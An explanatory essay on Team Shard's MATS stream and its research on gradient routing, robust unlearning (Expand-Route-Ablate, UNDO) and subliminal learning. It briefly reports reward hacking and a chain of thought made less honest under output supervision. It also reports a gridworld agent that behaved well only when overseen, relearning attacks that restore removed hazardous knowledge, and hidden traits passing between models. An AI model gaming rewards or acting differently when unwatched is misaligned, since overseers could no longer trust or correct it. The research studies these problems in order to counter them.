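# Alex Cloud's MATS stream: gradient routing and robust unlearning

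## The stream, its cohorts and the problem it took up

Team Shard is a research group inside MATS, the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars programme, which pairs people new to AI safety research with experienced mentors. Alex Turner and Alex Cloud lead it together. Since 2024, much of its work has been about whether a developer can confine a capability to a known part of a neural network, or remove it so thoroughly that a little retraining does not bring it back. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, including things their developers would rather they did not learn, such as knowledge useful for building weapons. The usual safety training stops a model from showing that knowledge most of the time, but does not remove it from the network.

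MATS runs twelve-week cohorts, mostly in Berkeley, California, and some participants continue for another six to twelve months in London. The programme called its participants scholars for years and now mostly calls them fellows. For the cohort of June to August 2026, MATS offered housing, an office, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing. By the time it recruited for its ninth cohort, MATS reported that more than 450 researchers had taken part.

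The name Team Shard predates the present arrangement. In *Team Shard Status Report*, Udell (2022) described a "nebulous alignment research collective" that was nominally part of the MATS stream of another mentor, John Wentworth. Its core members in the programme were David Udell, Michael Einhorn and Quintin Pope. The name came from shard theory, which Pope and Turner had developed earlier that year. According to this theory, the behaviour of a trained agent, human or artificial, comes from many learned drives, called shards, rather than one fixed goal. Each shard activates in situations like those where it formed. The 2022 group trained an agent to play a simple coin-collecting game and planned to test whether it had learned to seek only the coins or also the things that usually led to them. Turner became a MATS mentor the following winter, and Team Shard became the name of Turner's stream.

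In November 2026, MATS's *Team Shard* page listed a single stream with Turner and Cloud as joint mentors, and Cloud has no separate stream.

### The cohorts

Turner's first cohorts worked mostly on steering vectors, which are directions in a network's internal activity that a user can add while the model runs to change its output, for instance to make its tone more positive. According to MATS's *Alex Turner* profile, that work went from maze-solving agents in MATS 3.0 to the automatic discovery of new model behaviours in MATS 5.0. Steering leaves the trained network unchanged, but in MATS 6.0, in the summer of 2024, the stream turned to the training process.

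That cohort had four scholars: Cloud, Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, Evžen Wybitul and Joseph Miller. Cloud already had a statistics PhD and several years of experience in applied reinforcement learning at Riot Games and Amazon, according to MATS's *Alex Cloud* profile. By October the four had released a paper with Turner. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to choose which parts of a network learn from which data. Cloud became co-mentor at the start of the next cohort and also took a job at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

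Bruce Lee, Addie Foote, Alex Infanger, Leni Shor and Harish Kamath joined the stream for MATS 7.0, in the winter of 2025, and Goldman-Wetzler worked with them. They studied unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses a chosen capability. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed that training a fresh network to copy the altered model makes this loss much harder to reverse. The paper was a spotlight at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

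Ariana Azarbal and Luke Marks were on the team in MATS 8.0, in the summer of 2025. Azarbal's project became *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming without Modifying the Specification*. Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is scoring well on a training objective without doing the task as intended. As Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, recontextualization uses a prompt that invites the bad behaviour when updating the model, but not when the model produces the answers it will learn from. A related technique uses such a prompt throughout training and drops it afterwards. Recontextualization reduced gaming without changing the faulty objective. Another paper from that summer, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, showed that training a model against a monitor that sees only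 the model's final outputs can still make its written-out reasoning less honest.

MATS 9.0 ran from January to March 2026. Boyd Kane and Jo Jiao both place themselves on Team Shard, and they gave a talk at the closing symposium on a method for exposing hidden behaviours in models. Jake Ward and Shawn Hu, who share first authorship of the 2026 gradient routing paper on reward hacking, give MATS as their affiliation but don't name a cohort. They were probably also in MATS 9.0, though the evidence is circumstantial. In its summary of the symposium, MATS (2026) mentioned a team that had proposed gradient routing "to localize and disable bad behavior", and Ward and Hu thank Kane and Jiao for discussions. Hu's résumé also lists an earlier stint in the first MATS cohort, from September to December 2021.

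Aria Wong, the third author, was in MATS 9.0 under a different mentor, Neel Nanda. *Steering RL Training* (2025), a paper in which Wong, Engels and Nanda compare remedies for reward hacking, grew out of Nanda's training phase for that cohort. Wong contributed to the Team Shard project by helping early on to build environments in which a model can reward-hack. Turner and Cloud also recruited for the summer 2026 cohort, but the programme's page on the stream lists no scholars.

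### Mentoring, and where scholars went

Kane wrote a first-hand account of the ninth cohort, *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*. The team spent about five of the twelve weeks on exploration, running small experiments to find out early whether an idea would fail before committing to it. Kane's impression is that most other MATS teams settle on a project within two weeks. The week centred on a Thursday morning meeting of just under an hour, in which Kane and a teammate presented their results, heard criticism and planned the next round. Kane described Thursday as "where experiments went to die and then be reborn again". Between meetings, the mentors answered questions on Slack when their full-time jobs allowed, and a research manager, Bryce Woodworth, helped keep the work moving.

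Money was also a constraint. MATS budgeted $1,000 of computing per fellow per week, and Kane and the teammate asked for another $3,000. A few fellows elsewhere in the programme who worked on reinforcement learning spent more than $40,000 in three months. Limited budgets probably help explain why so much of the stream's evidence comes from small models.

Cloud's share of the mentoring seems to have shrunk. In December 2025, *Apply for Alignment Mentorship from TurnTrout and Alex Cloud* offered each scholar a meeting of about 45 minutes a week with each mentor. (TurnTrout is Turner's online name.) A later version offers a weekly meeting only with Turner, plus "sporadic meetings with Alex Cloud". Neither version fits well with MATS's own listing, which in October 2026 still advertised more than two hours of one-to-one meetings a week.

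The two mentors show applicants an impressive list of former scholars. Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler went to Anthropic. Marks went to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, where Jiao was also an intern in the summer of 2026. Lisa Thiergart, from MATS 3.0, became a research lead at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and then a senior director at the SL5 task force. Several others joined Anthropic's fellowship for new researchers. In one of the warm testimonials, Infanger credits Cloud with teaching the practical skills of designing, coding and running experiments, and calls working with Cloud one of the great privileges of a research career.

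But Turner and Cloud chose which careers and testimonials to show on a page meant to attract applicants, so we can learn little from them about the typical scholar. Across the whole programme, MATS says 80 percent of its pre-2025 alumni work in AI safety or security, but it admits people who already want such work, so some of them would surely have ended up there anyway.

### Why a removed capability comes back

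A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations, and what it does depends on a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. Training usually starts from random values. The network makes a prediction on an example (for a language model, which word or piece of a word comes next), and a loss function turns the size of the error into a single number, L. The gradient of L gives, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. Training then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

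θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters together, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Backpropagation is the procedure that makes the gradient cheap to compute. It starts at the loss and works backwards through the network. If the output of a unit v feeds into later units u, then

∂L/∂v = Σᵤ (∂L/∂u) · (∂u/∂v)

so each unit's share of the blame comes from the units after it. Nothing in this sorts what the network learns by subject. A document about viruses and a document about baking can adjust the same parameters, and the resulting knowledge ends up spread through the network in a way that nobody chose and nobody can easily read.

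Machine unlearning tries to remove a chosen part of what a model learned in training. In privacy work, the goal is a model equivalent to one that never saw certain records. Team Shard instead aims to remove capabilities. In Lee and colleagues' set-up, the developer has a trained model, a forget set of examples of what the model should not be able to do, a retain set of examples of what it should still do well, and a large amount of unlabelled text. The two labelled sets need not come from the original training data. To succeed, the new model must do well on a test of the retained skills and badly on a test of the forgotten ones. The unlearning must also be "robust", meaning that the model still does badly on the forgotten skills after someone has made a serious effort to draw them out.

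One way to get such a model is data filtering, which means training from scratch with the unwanted data left out. Researchers treat it as the gold standard for removal, but it's expensive and imperfect. Somebody has to label the entire training collection, and Cloud and colleagues point out that existing filters rely on simple heuristics and blacklists, which are poor at catching harmful content and can remove valuable writing from marginalised groups. If the developer discovers the problem only after training, filtering also means paying for another full training run.

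So most unlearning methods start from a finished model and adjust it. This is finetuning, a short extra round of training on a small set of examples. One method that serves as a standard comparison is RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. It works on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from layer to layer, and it minimises the sum of two losses:

L(θ) = L_misdirect(θ) + L_preserve(θ)

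The first term pushes the activations at certain layers towards a random direction whenever the model reads forget-set text. The second keeps the activations on retain-set text close to their values in the original model. Both terms use mean squared error. On forget-set topics, later layers then receive something close to noise instead of information about virology, for example, and the model can no longer answer coherently.

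The researchers who devised RMU also built a common test for unlearning, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. Its multiple-choice questions cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and their answers stand in for knowledge too dangerous to publish. After successful unlearning, a model should do no better than guessing on WMDP and about as well as before on everything else.

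But a guessing-level score doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. The model may still have all of it, with a shallow adjustment keeping it from reaching the output. Refusals are ambiguous in the same way. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, discourages unwanted answers to common requests while leaving the underlying capability intact, as Lee and colleagues note, and a cleverly worded prompt can then still elicit them. It isn't surprising that finetuning suppresses knowledge without removing it, since the loss measures whether the model's behaviour or activations have changed, and blocking a route to the answer probably takes a smaller change than removing the knowledge behind it. Cloud and colleagues cite two earlier studies suggesting that networks "bypass" an undesired concept more readily than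 they lose it.

To tell the two models apart, a tester has to try to bring the capability back. In a relearning attack, the tester finetunes the model on the forget set and measures how fast its performance recovers. Lee and colleagues run the attack at several learning rates and count the most successful one, which seems right, since a real attacker would also keep whatever worked best. The filtered model is the baseline because it never trained on the subject and has to learn it anew. If the "unlearned" model reaches the same performance much sooner, the knowledge was still in its weights. A few steps of finetuning on a tiny number of examples can undo conventional unlearning methods. If a model's weights are public, almost anyone with modest computing power could therefore restore the supposedly deleted capability.

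Kane and Jiao's project applied the same asymmetry to detection. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), written with Elizabeth Donoway and Cloud, they finetune a suspect model on blatant examples of a behaviour while letting only a fraction of its parameters change. After 100 steps they score how strongly the model shows the behaviour, usually with another language model as judge, and divide that score by the one reached when all the parameters are finetuned. They repeat this for several fractions, for other behaviours, and for control models of similar size that they believe to be clean. They hypothesise that a model which already has the behaviour will show more of it under these restrictions than the controls do.

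Researchers have tried to remove the remaining knowledge by finding the part of the network that holds it and cutting that part out. According to Cloud and colleagues, models pruned in this way can also relearn the lost concept very quickly, perhaps because it is hard to identify the exact sub-network for a task once training is over. Attempts to map such circuits in ordinary models have had only modest success, which fits that explanation. Cloud and the other scholars of MATS 6.0 proposed to choose where the knowledge would be stored before the network had learned anything.

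## Gradient routing: choosing which parts of a network learn from which data

Gradient routing is a change to backpropagation that lets a developer choose which parts of a network learn from each training example. In an October 2024 talk, Turner summed up Cloud and colleagues' strategy as letting the model learn the unwanted capability but controlling where it learns it. If everything the model learns about viruses ends up in one known group of neurons, the developer can delete, or "ablate", those neurons after training.

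### How the method works

We can draw a network as a graph in which each node computes its output from the nodes before it, and the last node is the loss L. For every training example i, and every connection from a node v to a later node u, the developer may choose a weight α. The routed derivative, marked with a tilde, starts at the loss with a value of 1 and works backwards:

∂̃L/∂̃v = Σᵤ αⁱ(v,u) · (∂̃L/∂̃u) · (∂u/∂v)

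This is the backpropagation formula with α added, and setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks the learning signal through a connection, and an α between 0 and 1 weakens it. A negative α reverses the signal, so the parameters behind that connection move in the direction that makes the prediction worse. An α of 0 also cuts off the signal to any earlier part of the network whose only path to the loss runs through that connection, because each derivative depends on the ones after it.

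The weights affect only this backward pass. In the forward pass, when the network makes its prediction, every neuron takes part as usual.

Nobody has to choose millions of weights by hand. Cloud and colleagues put masks on the outputs of a few layers and use the same mask for a whole group of examples, such as the forget set. The change takes one line of code. If a is a layer's output and m is the mask, the line replaces a with

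m · a + (1 − m) · detach(a)

Here detach(a) has the same value as a, but the software treats it as a constant and sends no gradient through it. The two terms add up to a, so the prediction stays the same. The gradient flows only through the first term, which multiplies it by m. The extra computation is negligible.

A network with two neurons, A and B, can show the effect. Each neuron multiplies the input by its own weight, and the network adds the two results. If the input is 2 and both weights start at 0.5, each neuron outputs 1 and the network predicts 2. If the right answer is 4 and the loss is ½(prediction − answer)², the derivative of the loss is −2 with respect to each neuron's output and −2 × 2 = −4 with respect to each weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of ordinary training would raise both weights to 0.9.

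Suppose this is a forget example, so the developer sets the mask to 0 for A and 1 for B. A's weight stays at 0.5 and B's rises to 0.9. If we repeat the step until the network predicts 4, B outputs 3 and A still outputs 1. Deleting B then leaves a prediction of 1, which is what A alone would have given before training on the example. After ordinary training to the same point, both neurons would output 2, so deleting B would remove only half of what the network had learned.

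The example leaves out the weights on a neuron's outgoing connections, which also learn in a real network. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that masking a neuron's output doesn't stop forget data from updating those weights, and its later variant of gradient routing masks the parameters' gradients instead.

### Splitting digits and placing California

Cloud and colleagues' simplest experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained an autoencoder, which squeezes each image into a short code (here 32 numbers) and rebuilds the image from it. They routed the digits 0–4 to one half of the code and 5–9 to the other. To check the split, they trained a separate decoder to rebuild all ten digits from only the 5–9 half, without letting this training change the code. Its average error per pixel was 0.08 on 5–9 and 0.32 on 0–4, where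 it produced almost the same blur for every image.

Leaving out data doesn't produce this split by itself. An ordinary autoencoder trained only on 5–9 learns a code from which a decoder can rebuild 0–4 just as well, since handwritten digits share so many strokes. Routing produced the split only with a penalty on large values in the code. The same kind of penalty, combined with training on 5–9 alone, gave errors of 0.11 and 0.27 without routing, so the penalty accounted for much of the split in this experiment. Routing mattered more when the autoencoder had to learn all ten digits, because the penalties without routing then produced no split. A similar experiment with photographs in 100 categories also produced a split, but accuracy fell significantly.

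The next experiment used a language model with 303 million parameters, which the team trained on educational web pages. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their layers pass information through the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer takes as input and adds to. Whenever the next token was "California", the team blocked the gradient in layers 6 to 18 for every position in that list except one. They did not change the gradients for other tokens.

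After training, they looked for the tokens most closely aligned with the chosen position. "California" ranked first, followed closely by Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento, none of which they had routed. Yosemite, Schwarzenegger and almonds appeared further down the top 300, along with some apparent noise such as "timeout" and "villain". Changing the value at that one position while the model ran was enough to steer it. Four of the paper's five steered samples mention California, although one of them calls the state's wine industry the third largest in Florida. The fifth sample is about the vagus nerve.

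### Expand, Route, Ablate

For unlearning, the team turned this into a three-step method called Expand, Route, Ablate. Their most thorough test used a 28-million-parameter model and simple children's stories written by a language model. The forget set was every story containing a word such as "tree", "forest" or "woodland", about a fifth of the total.

1. Expand: they added 64 new neurons to each of the first five layers.
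2. Route: they trained the whole model from scratch. On retain stories every parameter learned normally. On forget stories the new neurons learned normally, while a mask weakened or reversed the signal to the original neurons in those layers. Its strength depended on the token. "Tree", which appeared only in forget stories, got the strongest mask, with a weight of −0.75. "Bird" got a milder one, and "the" got none.
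3. Ablate: they deleted the new neurons, then finetuned the model very briefly on 64 retain stories to repair the damage.

They compared the recipe with data filtering, RMU and DEMix. DEMix, introduced in *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan et al., 2021), gives a language model separate expert modules for different kinds of text, which a developer can add, mix or remove. The version in this test had one expert for labelled forget stories and another for everything else, and the team deleted the forget expert at the end.

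The important variable was the share of forget stories that were labelled. All the methods treated an unlabelled forget story as a retain story, as would happen if a real labeller missed it. The team then measured how much the loss on forget stories rose, and how much of that rise remained after a relearning attack with 64 forget stories.

With complete labels, data filtering was the most robust to the attack. RMU produced the highest loss before the attack, but most of that advantage disappeared afterwards. Expand, Route, Ablate did about as well as RMU once Cloud and colleagues corrected for its general damage to the model, and applying RMU on top of it worked better than either alone. With incomplete labels, Expand, Route, Ablate outperformed every other method, including filtering, both before and after the attack. However, it reduced performance on retain stories, and the reduction grew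 with the amount of data routed.

The team also trained a control model with the same extra neurons, deletion and repair, but no routing. Deleting its extra neurons made almost no difference, so routing must have put the knowledge in the routed model's extra neurons.

Samples from the models suggest that a routed and ablated model isn't quite the same as one that never read about trees. Given an opening about a big oak tree, a model trained on filtered data wrote a fluent story in which the tree is a character named Bob who goes shopping for thread, while the routed and ablated model produced broken sentences. The latter sometimes made errors on an unrelated opening too. In one story, the characters find a toy "under a big, and the boy was very happy", where the word "tree" is probably missing.

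The authors worry that the reversed signal may only teach the original neurons to avoid certain words, while the new neurons counteract this. Deleting the new neurons would then raise the loss without removing much knowledge. Their preliminary measurements are evidence against this. Compared with the filtered model, the ablated model did worse on the forget-story tokens that were not routed and slightly better on those that were. If the original neurons had only learned to avoid the routed words, the pattern should have been the opposite.

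### Virology in a larger model

The team then tried to remove knowledge of virology from a model with 700 million parameters. They trained it on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text, plus roughly half of WMDP's biology forget set. They routed just 20 tokens, including "COVID", "genome", "vaccine" and "cell", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers.

Deleting those neurons damaged the model badly, raising its loss more on ordinary text (by 1.94) than on virology (1.69). The team repaired it with 32 steps of training on ordinary text, then ran a 20-step relearning attack on two virology documents. At the attack's best point, the loss on virology was still 0.182 above its original level, compared with 0.032 for ordinary text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation hardly changed the virology figure (0.171), so the effect had spread well beyond those tokens.

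A reader of the team's LessWrong post objected that this comparison was uneven. The repair used plenty of fresh ordinary text, while the attack reused the same two documents, so virology would naturally recover less. Cloud and colleagues agreed and repeated the test, retraining on the original mixture of ordinary and virology text twelve times with different data. Ordinary text recovered almost completely, while virology stayed about 0.1 above its starting point.

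This suggests that the model lost some of its knowledge of virology, but not much. A rise of 0.1 in this loss means the model gives the correct next token roughly 10 percent less probability than before. The model could still know a great deal of virology, and the experiment didn't test whether it could answer the WMDP questions.

### An agent with few labels

The last experiment applied routing to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. It concerned scalable oversight, the problem of training a system well when people can check only some of what it does. The agent moved around a 5×5 grid and was meant to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The diamond's square and the ghost's square each had a fixed chance of being under oversight. If the agent ended on one without oversight, the trainers knew that it had reached either the diamond or the ghost, but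 not which. But the agent could see which squares were under oversight, so it could learn to behave well only when someone was checking.

The obvious method punished the agent for every ghost the trainers could see and rewarded it for reaching anything else. The agent learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to walk to nearby ghosts without it. With filtering, the agent trained only on the labelled episodes and failed to learn good behaviour when oversight was below 40 percent.

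Cloud and colleagues rewarded the agent for reaching either square. Its network had two expert modules, one for diamond and one for ghost, and a gate that set how much each contributed. When an episode had a label, they sent the learning signal to only one of the experts and trained the gate to favour it. Unlabelled episodes updated the whole network. After training, they fixed the gate so that only the diamond expert acted.

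The agent did noticeably better than the alternatives with oversight as low as 1 percent, and at 5 percent it matched methods that had six times as many labels. It almost never sought out a ghost, but it would walk into one on the shortest path to the diamond. With enough training, an idealised filter that could see every outcome scored higher than the agent.

### Absorption, and why not just filter the data?

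A developer needs labels to decide which data to route, but could use the same labels to filter out the bad data, which is simpler. When the labels are complete, filtering is also better. In the story experiment, it removed the capability more robustly and did less harm to other capabilities.

The case for routing is that labels are usually incomplete, and that it can deal with some of the data the labels miss. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption and explain it in three steps:

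1. Routing some labelled data to a region creates features there that are useful for a wider range of data.
2. Those features also take part in predictions on related data without labels, and make the errors on it smaller.
3. Smaller errors mean smaller gradients, so the rest of the network has less reason to learn the same features.

Suppose that B in the two-neuron network has already learned to output 3 from labelled examples, and the network then trains on a similar example that is missing its label. Both neurons are active, so the network predicts 4 and the error is zero. A's weight therefore doesn't change, even though no mask protects it. If the developer had filtered out the labelled examples instead, B wouldn't have learned from them. The network would still predict 2, and the unlabelled example would raise both weights. In real training, labelled and unlabelled examples are mixed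 together from the start, so A will learn something from the unlabelled ones before B has learned to predict well.

DEMix doesn't benefit from absorption because it also separates the experts in the forward pass. The unlabelled example would go to A alone. A would output 1, which is 3 short of the answer, and would learn the capability from scratch, no matter how well B had already learned it. In the story experiment, deleting the DEMix forget expert improved predictions on forget stories whenever any labels were missing. The forget expert had trained only on the labelled forget stories, while the other expert had trained on the much larger remainder, including the unlabelled forget stories. In their research agenda *Selective modularity* (2025), Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler warn that a gate can cause the same failure if it switches a module off on the data the module should absorb.

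In 2024, absorption was a hypothesis consistent with the results. Shilov and colleagues later found more direct evidence for it by measuring gradients in a routed model with the masks off. Text of the kind to be forgotten still mostly updated the designated region.

I'm more cautious about applying the story experiment's results to real labelling. The team chose at random which forget stories to label, so the unlabelled ones were similar to the labelled ones. A real labeller is more likely to miss unusual or well-disguised documents, which may share fewer features with the labelled ones. The California and virology experiments are closer to real labelling because they affected related words that weren't labelled, but one removed nothing and the other removed only a little.

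### What it cost

In their agenda, Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler treat the loss of general performance as the main obstacle, as did readers of the original post. One commenter noted that earlier forms of modular training never caught on because a network that shares all its parameters performs better. Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that their recipe hurt performance a lot in the story experiment. One of them put the chance of finding a configuration that is much more stable and does less harm to performance at about 40 percent, and saw no point in scaling up without one.

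The results also depended heavily on which data the team routed, how many neurons it set aside and how strong it made the masks. Tuning these settings takes little compute on a small model, but might take too much on a large one. In the language experiments, the team chose each token's mask without considering the surrounding words. This worked surprisingly well for trees, but may be harder for a concept such as dishonesty, which isn't tied to particular words.

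Cloud and colleagues describe the grid as a simplistic setting, and they expect different difficulties depending on what a developer wants to remove. Skills overlap, so it may be impossible to delete those of a criminal hacker without harming those of a security researcher. A tendency to use skills harmfully might be easier to isolate. But once it is gone, the remaining modules have to act in situations they never handled during training, and retraining them to cope could bring the tendency back.

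Another commenter wanted comparisons with more unlearning methods, including some designed for incomplete labels. The team considered RMU reasonably representative of methods that alter an already trained model, but agreed that the evidence was still limited. Goldman-Wetzler had also led an unsuccessful attempt to make Expand, Route, Ablate work by finetuning an existing model. As with filtering, a developer who discovers a dangerous capability after training would therefore have to retrain from random weights.

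## Removing a capability and merely suppressing it

Finetuning a finished model takes less compute than retraining it. Lee and colleagues tested the best result finetuning could achieve by training a model to give almost exactly the same outputs as one that had never learned the unwanted capability. The finetuned model still relearned the capability much faster than the other model learned it.

### Identical outputs, different weights

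They ran the experiment in two small settings. In the language setting, the aim was to keep English and forget Korean. The reference model had 100 million parameters and trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean. A second model with the same design, the oracle, trained only on the English. In the arithmetic setting, the reference model learned all four basic operations alongside ordinary English text, while the oracle got more English in place of the multiplication and division problems.

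The team then used distillation, which means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's loss measures how far its probabilities for the next token are from the teacher's:

D(p‖q) = Σᵥ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the two probabilities are equal for every token.

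The team trained two students to match the oracle, one starting from the reference model's weights and the other from random weights. The loss fell almost to zero for both, so both behaved like the oracle on the forget data as well as the retain data. The team then ran a 500-step relearning attack on the oracle and both students. The student that started from the reference model's weights recovered the capability quickly at every learning rate, while the one that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the oracle.

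A tiny network shows how two models can behave alike but learn at very different speeds. The network multiplies its input by a weight w, which stores a skill, and then by a weight g, which controls whether the result reaches the output. Suppose g starts at 0 in two models, so both always output 0, but w is 3 in the model with a suppressed skill and 0.1 in the model that never learned it. Both are then trained on an input of 1 whose right answer is 3, with half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1. After one step, g rises to 0.9 in the suppressed model, which outputs 2.7. In the other model, g rises to only 0.03, and the output is 0.003.

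### Distilling a suppressed model

A developer who already had an oracle wouldn't need to unlearn anything, so Lee and colleagues replaced the oracle with a reference model that a developer could make. They used ordinary unlearning to suppress the model's unwanted capability, then distilled the model into a randomly initialized network. They called this procedure Unlearn-and-Distill.

They tried it with three unlearning methods. RMU scrambles a model's activations on forget data. Gradient Difference minimises −L_forget + L_retain, which makes the model's predictions worse on forget data and keeps them good on retain data. Maximising Entropy replaces the first term with a penalty that pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability on forget data.

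Lee and colleagues compare the distilled student to someone in an algebra class whose teacher pretends not to know algebra. With all three methods, the student relearned more slowly than the model that had only gone through unlearning, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The unlearning step needed labels for less than 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, and the distillation step used the rest without labels.

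The teacher's outputs have to show little of the unwanted skill, though. RMU did badly in the arithmetic setting. Its teacher had 62 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8 percent on multiplication and division, compared with 80 percent and 1.3 percent for Maximising Entropy. The student trained on the RMU teacher relearned the skill faster than the other students, probably because the teacher's outputs still carried traces of it.

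### UNDO: damaging the model and repairing it

Distilling into a random network took about as much computing as retraining on filtered data, which surprised even the team. One of them suspected that the settings for distillation were inefficient, or that the original models had trained too briefly and so made retraining look cheap. To reduce the cost, the team developed a version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts the student partway between the old model and a random one:

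1. Unlearn: suppress the capability with an ordinary method. The result is the teacher.
2. Noise: copy the teacher and damage every weight in the copy.
3. Distil: train the damaged copy on the teacher's outputs until it regains at least 95 percent of the teacher's performance on retain data, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once.

The damage follows the formula

θ_student = (1 − α)θ + αβN

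where θ is a weight in the suppressed model and N is a random number of the kind developers use to initialise a new network. The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old weight disappears, and β scales the noise. Take a weight of 0.50, with α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and N = 0.20. The old weight contributes 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.200 and the noise contributes 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.012, so the new weight is 0.212. Most of the damage in this example comes from shrinking the weight. Indeed, Lee and colleagues found that β mattered much less than α, and that shrinking without any noise could also work.

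They measured robustness on a scale where 0 is the suppressed model and 1 is the model trained on filtered data. In the language setting, robustness and computing both rose roughly linearly with α, and even α = 0.2 made a noticeable difference. In arithmetic, they saw little benefit below α = 0.55. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the robustness of data filtering with 60 to 80 percent of the computing. It was also more robust than methods designed to resist relearning, such as Sharpness-Aware Minimization, which looks for weights that can change slightly without much effect on the model's performance.

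A robustly unlearned model can still be taught the removed skill. The attackers could train on 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic and choose the best of nine learning rates. Under that attack, even the arithmetic oracle, which had never learned the skill, reached 50 percent on it.

Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, liked the idea but found the results underwhelming. Getting halfway to the robustness of filtering takes around 30 percent of the cost of training from scratch, which Roger called "brutally expensive"; he had hoped for near-perfect robustness at 1 percent. Lee and colleagues replied that developers often distil their models anyway, to make them cheaper to run, and could add an unlearning step first at little extra cost. That is a good argument for Unlearn-and-Distill but a weaker one for UNDO, because a developer already training a fresh student has less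 reason to start from a damaged one. Roger conceded that a small UNDO run could be a useful trial before an expensive distillation.

The results on a real pretrained model were weaker. The team applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and tried to remove the hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP tests. They used α = 0.25 and no noise, which reduced every weight by a quarter. UNDO slowed relearning across seven kinds of attack. But the model scored 4.88 percent lower on average on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and other methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and general performance.

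Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled for too short a time, using only 0.015 percent as much text as the original pretraining collection. They may well be right, but the evidence for a clear advantage over rival methods still comes only from small models that the team trained for the purpose.

### What a teacher's outputs can leak

Roger also questioned whether distillation adds anything beyond data filtering. Roger guessed that an RMU model produces something like noise when a text looks harmful and behaves normally otherwise. If so, the model works as a classifier of harmful text, and a developer could instead use the same few labels to train an ordinary classifier and filter the data with it.

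Addie Foote answered that distillation can pass on information through harmless text. Suppose a company has data centres in two places and a developer wants a model to forget one of them. The developer removes every sentence that names this place, but keeps a sentence about the other. At the point where that sentence names the location, an unaltered teacher gives some probability to both places, so the student learns about both. Filtering the text isn't enough in this case, so the developer has to change the teacher's predictions.

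The team had seen something like this in a preliminary experiment with children's stories, where the student did well on the forget stories even though they had left those stories out of the distillation data. Suppressing the capability before distillation didn't always solve the problem either. When they made a small teacher unlearn stories about trees and then distilled it, the student was still vulnerable to relearning, which Lee and colleagues say wouldn't have happened with data filtering.

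This affects how far we can trust the Korean result. The team found that leaving out the forget data did work in that case, but English and Korean texts have little in common, while a story about a forest is much closer to one about a garden. Dangerous virology is probably closer to the forest case, because it shares most of its vocabulary and concepts with ordinary biology.

### Subliminal learning and the damaged copy

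In 2025 Cloud and other researchers described a way that traits can pass between models, which they named subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of cats, and had it produce unrelated data, such as number sequences. A student model trained on this data sometimes acquired the trait, even after the researchers removed explicit references to it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that the original experiments found no such transfer between independently initialised models, and that a mathematical analysis offered an explanation based on shared starting weights.

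A simplified calculation gives the idea. Let the student's starting weights be θ₀ and the teacher's be θ₀ + d, where d is small. On any input, their outputs differ by about J·d, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJd. The dot product of this change with d is

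η · |J·d|²

which is never negative. The step therefore can't take the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the two models start from unrelated weights, d isn't small and the calculation doesn't apply.

In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal essay, Bruce Lee used subliminal learning to explain why distillation into a fresh network works. Lee argued that a randomly initialised student can't inherit the teacher's hidden traits, because they pass only between models that share an initialisation. Lee suggested that distillation might even turn a model that only pretends to be aligned into one that really is. Later evidence suggests that a different initialisation doesn't block hidden traits completely. Tang and colleagues compared many pairs of small language models. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 percent of students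 showed a stronger preference for the teacher's favourite animal than any control student did, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When teacher and student differed in both initialisation and the order of their training data, 19 percent did, with a median of 0.8 points.

So a fresh start greatly weakens the transfer but doesn't always prevent it. However, these students had already been pretrained and may have developed similar internal structures on their own, whereas a student with random weights has no such structures yet. A liking for bears is also much simpler to pass on than knowledge of virology.

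UNDO's student, by contrast, starts as a damaged copy of its teacher. If the noise is about as large as the weights on average, then with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1 the student's starting weights still have a correlation of about 0.99 with the teacher's. Distillation might therefore rebuild some of the hidden knowledge along with the wanted skills. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives another reason to expect this. According to that paper, a trait passes between models that share the internal structures linking the trait to small shifts in their outputs. A damaged copy probably keeps many of those structures.

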